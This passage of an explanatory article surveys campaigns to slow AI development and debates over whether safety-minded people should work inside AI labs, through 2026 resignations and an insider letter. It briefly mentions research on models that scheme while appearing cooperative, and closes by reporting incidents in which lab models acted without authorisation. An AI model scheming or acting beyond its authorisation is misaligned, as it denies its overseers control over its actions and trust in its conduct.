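| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Labs, then governments | Six months without training models stronger than GPT-4 | Open letter |
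| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | Governments and the public | Indefinite worldwide moratorium | Treaty backed by force |
| PauseAI, since 2023 | Governments and lab executives | Treaty; executives' support for a joint pause | Lobbying, lawful protest |
| Stop AI | Labs and the public | Permanent ban | Civil disobedience |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Other labs | Safeguards before each new limit | Agreement between labs |

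### Did lc influence the later campaigns?

The only direct link in the record is that Grace mentioned lc once, agreeing that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. She did not credit lc with the case for slowing AI. A reviewer recalled reading her first draft about a year and a half before reviewing the essay, which dates the draft to roughly the middle of 2022, a few months after lc's post. She may have been working on the idea before that, and other people certainly had been. One LessWrong user remembered suggesting to Yudkowsky in July 2021 that making capabilities work seem embarrassing would help. Yudkowsky replied that human psychology did not work that way.

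The reviewer who had seen the draft guessed that Grace's essay was very influential, but said it was hard to tell. The reviewer and many others began to treat slowing AI as a goal around the time the essay appeared. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks earlier, and GPT-4 followed in March. Many people who had never heard of Grace became alarmed about AI in those months, so the timing alone cannot show how much she contributed.

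Another reviewer thought that lc and Yudkowsky's article in TIME had both greatly expanded what people could respectably propose, and praised lc for doing so first. lc was first by almost a year, but Yudkowsky did not mention lc and gave his own reasons for speaking out, including the reactions of people outside the industry. The pause letter cites neither lc nor Grace, and no known evidence connects lc with the founding of PauseAI or Stop AI.

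Some of the reluctance lc described also persisted after the essay. In October 2025, *Plan 1 and Plan 2* complained that many people in AI safety still would not publicly support an international agreement to stop the race, even though such an agreement and work on making a race go well "are not opposed to each other". lc had said much the same about outreach and alignment research. None of these campaigns includes the more distinctive part of lc's proposal, an institution devoted to outreach among researchers.

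## Is it better to work inside the labs or to oppose them?

A commenter on lc's essay said that researchers at DeepMind took alignment at least a little seriously, and asked whether researchers at Meta who didn't care about it would build AGI instead if the campaign worked at DeepMind. The commenter added that persuasion never gets everyone to leave a field, only the people who worry most, so the least worried would be left to build AGI.

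lc accepted this for people doing genuine alignment work, but thought a researcher's concern about alignment mattered little if their actual work was bringing AGI closer. Nobody would tell Iranian nuclear scientists with doubts to stay on as a check on their more radical colleagues. lc also pointed to a DeepMind announcement about AI agents with general abilities, and thought it naive to expect people whose names were on it to restrain anyone.

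In the same reply, lc described a fallback that they thought might be more plausible, in which outreach produces researchers who become worried but keep their jobs out of inertia. Those researchers could still push their labs towards alignment research and help create safeguards. lc's plan therefore had room for insiders, as long as they could change something.

### The case for keeping the alliance

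Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, took up lc's question in August 2022, in the essay that imagined a "fossil fuel community". He said readers often asked why the safety movement did not oppose AI companies, and called it a great question. He began his answer by saying that people worried about AI safety had helped start all the leading labs, and that most of the $580 million Anthropic had raised came from people in or near the movement who believed the company's promises.

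Alexander expected a shaming campaign to hurt the companies most susceptible to shame, which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook that cared less about safety. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044, and stressed that he had made up the dates.

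The answer depends on how pessimistic the reader is. Suppose that everyone alive in 2040 has 40 years left, and that a good superintelligence would not lengthen their lives. Write *p* for the chance that OpenAI's system kills everyone and *q* for the chance that Facebook's does. If OpenAI builds it, the average person can expect 40(1 − *p*) more years. If Facebook does, they can expect 4 + 36(1 − *q*). Waiting for Facebook is better whenever

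*q* < (10/9) × *p*.

Someone who puts OpenAI's risk at 50% should prefer to wait only if Facebook's risk is below about 56%. If OpenAI's risk is 10%, Facebook's must be below about 11%. If OpenAI's risk is above 90%, waiting is better even if Facebook's system is certain to kill everyone. So Alexander's question is a serious problem for a moderate pessimist but a much smaller one for the readers lc had in mind. Counting future generations would favour the more careful lab. Progress on alignment during the extra four years would favour waiting, and Alexander conceded that the real gap might be thirty years.

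Alexander also listed what the AI safety movement would lose by fighting the labs. The labs paid for safety teams that did good work, and gave them the latest models. Most AI researchers outside the safety field were neutral or friendly towards the movement, but a fight might lead them to see its members the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. The labs might also help with stopgaps, such as a shared policy on publishing dangerous results. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, sometimes said he might slow down near superintelligence. Alexander found the case for turning against the labs "pretty slim", though he was more open to regulation, including rules that the companies would support.

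### Would someone worse take the job?

Remmelt (2024), a critic of the labs, disputed the value of their safety teams in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. Remmelt argued that safety researchers cannot keep up with engineers who make models ever more complex and connect them to more of the outside world. Methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products, and research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas. Commercial pressure can change an employee's job until they must choose between doing work they never signed up for and losing their position. A visible safety team also helps the lab recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

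A commenter answered with the replacement argument, which holds that if safety-minded people leave or avoid the labs, less careful people will take their places. The lab would still advertise its concern for safety, only slightly less well. Beliefs inside an organisation also tend to converge, so removing the people who keep raising the danger makes everyone else less worried. The commenter extended the argument to capabilities jobs, because researchers in those jobs may see work that a lab keeps from its safety team, and because colleagues can't dismiss a worried engineer as easily as someone whose job is to worry.

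80,000 Hours, which also replied to Remmelt, thought in 2024 that working at a lab could be the best career step for some of its readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. In its guidance, it also urged great care before joining an organisation that might do enormous harm, and said that whether to join depended on the person and the role. Remmelt pointed out that people could click straight from its job board to an application without reading this guidance. The listings included IT support and prompt engineering. After an earlier complaint, 80,000 Hours had removed one software job because it looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement.

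Remmelt thought the replacement argument wrongly treated each job as a separate decision. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the labs, a whole community would learn that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain. Remmelt would rather the labs hired less talented people who looked sketchy.

Another problem is that employees at every lab can use the replacement argument at the same time, each pointing to the others. Its strength depends on how close and how careless the rivals are, which insiders may misjudge. Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, heard from a source he trusted that OpenAI's employees believed other labs had already matched the advances behind its reasoning model o1. The other labs were actually well behind, and the release helped them more than OpenAI had expected.

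The argument also works better for some jobs than for others. A lab can replace an ordinary engineer fairly easily, so a resignation barely slows it down. But that engineer also gives up little influence by leaving, if Greenblatt is right to doubt that normal employees can sway high-stakes decisions by pressuring leaders. A researcher who is hard to replace slows the lab more by leaving but may have real influence by staying, so the choice depends much more on how they would use that influence.

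### Access from outside

One reason to take a job at a lab is to study its most advanced models, but Greenblatt got employee-level access to Anthropic's models as a contractor. He was studying how a model might come to scheme, or pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. He had already done most of the project at Redwood, and the access let him run better versions of some experiments. He remained bound by confidentiality, and outsiders get this kind of access only if a lab chooses to give it.

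Buck Shlegeris, also at Redwood, tries to get AI companies to adopt relatively cheap safety measures. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025) argued that this work is good for a person's judgement, because company researchers know the subject well enough to notice a weak argument, and he can see whether they act on his requests. Campaigners for radical change, on this argument, mostly address people who know little about AI, so they have less reason to get the details right and more reason to repeat slogans.

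Shlegeris did not claim that this makes moderates right overall. He works outside the companies himself and thinks that working inside them poses a substantial risk to people's judgement, so his argument supports talking to the labs more than joining them. One reader thought he had underestimated the effect of friendship, because the better you know people, the harder it is to believe that their work does harm.

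Yudkowsky objected that moderates choose beliefs that sound reasonable, citing earlier forecasts that put AGI around 2050. Another commenter replied that a person can hold extreme beliefs and still use moderate methods. A PauseAI volunteer who had left a career in machine learning said Shlegeris's description of activists didn't match their experience. The volunteer described a campaign over DeepMind's broken testing commitments, in which the organisers had considered how DeepMind's staff would feel. The volunteer admitted that activists struggle to get a two-way conversation with people at the labs, but saw no need to choose, since radical demands can make an audience more willing to listen to moderate ones.

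### Treating the labs as enemies

Gabriel Alfour thought many kind, intelligent people are too reluctant to see anyone as an enemy. In *How to think about enemies*, he argued that supporters of nuclear power, for example, should recognise Greenpeace as an opponent. In the comments he applied the idea to the labs. People from the LessWrong community had introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, worked at OpenAI and founded Anthropic. At OpenAI, Christiano had helped develop a way to train models on human judgements of their answers. He did this as safety work, but it was instrumental in creating ChatGPT. Alfour thought anyone who regarded OpenAI as an enemy would have expected it to use all its research, including safety research, to advance capabilities.

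A critic in the same thread wanted better evidence before anyone called an organisation an enemy, and denied that LessWrong as a whole had supported the labs, since many of its users thought the labs' capabilities research was a disaster. Alfour answered that he was talking about what people had done, not how they felt. He has a point about the jobs and introductions, which a more hostile community would probably have withheld. It is much less clear that withholding them would have delayed AGI, because OpenAI could have hired other people to develop the same training method.

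Hostility also has drawbacks. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argued that groups that expect to have to destroy each other stop looking for arrangements that would benefit both. A commenter added that a researcher whom activists call a murderer might accept the label and feel free to do worse things. The commenter wanted activists to criticise what people do without labelling them. lc's remarks at EleutherAI were blunt but roughly met this standard. Alfour also wanted people to stay polite and professional with their enemies, so he and his critics disagreed more about whom to trust than about how to talk to them.

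### Staying and speaking out

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau, who posts as Ishual, proposed a middle course. They wanted people who join labs to reduce the risk, but would prefer a ban on AGI, to state that preference publicly. Those with influence should also get their lab to promise not to punish anyone for doing so and, if it refuses, make the refusal public. Bagiński and Buteau wanted the community to praise people who join a lab and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join quietly. They thought silence hid how many insiders favoured a ban and gave cover to people who wanted the job for other reasons.

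Several lab employees answered in the comments on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. One who did capabilities research at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless". The researcher thought a moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement, but preferred slowing progress by a factor of five to ten. They stayed because they wanted Anthropic in particular to have more influence, but would probably quit if large numbers of people at other labs felt the same way. Like a player in the middle range of Grace's game, this researcher would stop if the others did, whereas lc would presumably have told them to stop without waiting.

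A safety researcher at Google DeepMind declined to make such statements because they thought a ban was politically unrealistic. They thought a public call for one would go unnoticed or would annoy colleagues and reduce the researcher's own influence, so they preferred to circulate an internal memo. A commenter who had written a book in favour of a global stop agreed that changing a lab's culture from within might be better still, and thought that even a dozen respected employees could make the subject easier to discuss.

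The Google DeepMind researcher also said that a large company would probably stop letting an employee speak to the media if they kept criticising the race in interviews. The book's author considered that a reason to leave. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee recalled policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, which affected the projects people were willing to start.

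A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind once favoured quiet influence but changed their mind. They later recognised that they had been afraid to speak publicly even when they hardly cared about keeping the job. lc had noticed a similar inhibition on LessWrong in 2022, though employees also have a salary and a position to lose.

### An attempt to change Google DeepMind

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, spent the first months of 2026 trying to change Google's policy from within. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) described how he tried to stop Google from selling cloud services to immigration agencies, then turned to a proposed deal with the Pentagon. He wanted to prevent the military from using Google's AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

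Turner thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but might care about a few people it could not replace. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to help, and Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused similar demands from the Pentagon. According to The New York Times, the brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google.

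Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal for limits and oversight. Hassabis referred it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. In April Google signed the contract, which stated that the military should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no power to veto lawful uses. Turner left on 9 June without joining another AI company.

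Turner's account is good evidence that a determined employee can get the attention of the people in charge. It also suggests that this may achieve little when a government is pressing the company to do the opposite. But Turner acknowledged that readers can't check his descriptions of private conversations, and insiders may have prevented an even worse contract. Google had also withdrawn from a $100 million drone competition in February after an internal ethics review. The dispute was about military use, so it provides little evidence about whether employees could get a lab to slow its research.

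The case also bears on Alexander's hopes for Hassabis. After failing to win DeepMind a more independent structure, Hassabis had decided to build trust with Google's leaders and keep a say in their decisions. Turner asked what that had produced. In a shorter essay, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner called for binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that in August Hassabis gave up leadership of the unit and Dean left to found a startup. A lab whose influence depends on personal trust can lose it in a single reshuffle like this. Nothing public connects Dean's departure with the Pentagon deal, though several other employees said they had resigned over it.

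### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February. *The world is in peril* (Müller, 2026) described him as the company's head of AI safety and reported that he could not reconcile the work with his values. Jacob Coxon resigned in early September, after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing because they believed no rival would be as responsible, which is the replacement argument applied to a whole company.

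Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Within days his post had more than 115 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why it had spread when so many earlier warnings had not. It may have spread partly because Anthropic had largely escaped such criticism before and because two senior colleagues publicly backed some of his claims.

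One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its research teams, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Both still worked there when they wrote this. Their statements came close to what Bagiński and Buteau had asked for, but as Nolan reported them, neither called for a ban.

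Coxon fits lc's original plan better than Turner does. He worked on training more capable models, stopped, and urged other researchers to think about what they were doing. He did not ask all of them to quit, since they could also "call for different conditions" from inside. He also did not expose any particular wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. He thought that fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify continuing. His post drew enormous attention to the danger, but we can't tell from the number of views whether any researcher stopped work because of it.

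The evidence that employees can affect a lab's decisions is somewhat better when many of them act together. In July, more than 1,300 people at frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The Google DeepMind safety researcher had said in 2025 that they would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees publicly asked for everyone to be shut down. The signatories asked for much less than that, but their number suggests that many insiders will speak out if the request is moderate and others join them.

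Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to the letter, while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. The incidents gave both companies a strong reason to pause, so it is uncertain how much the letter contributed. The interruption at OpenAI was also short, and on 28 August the company began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.
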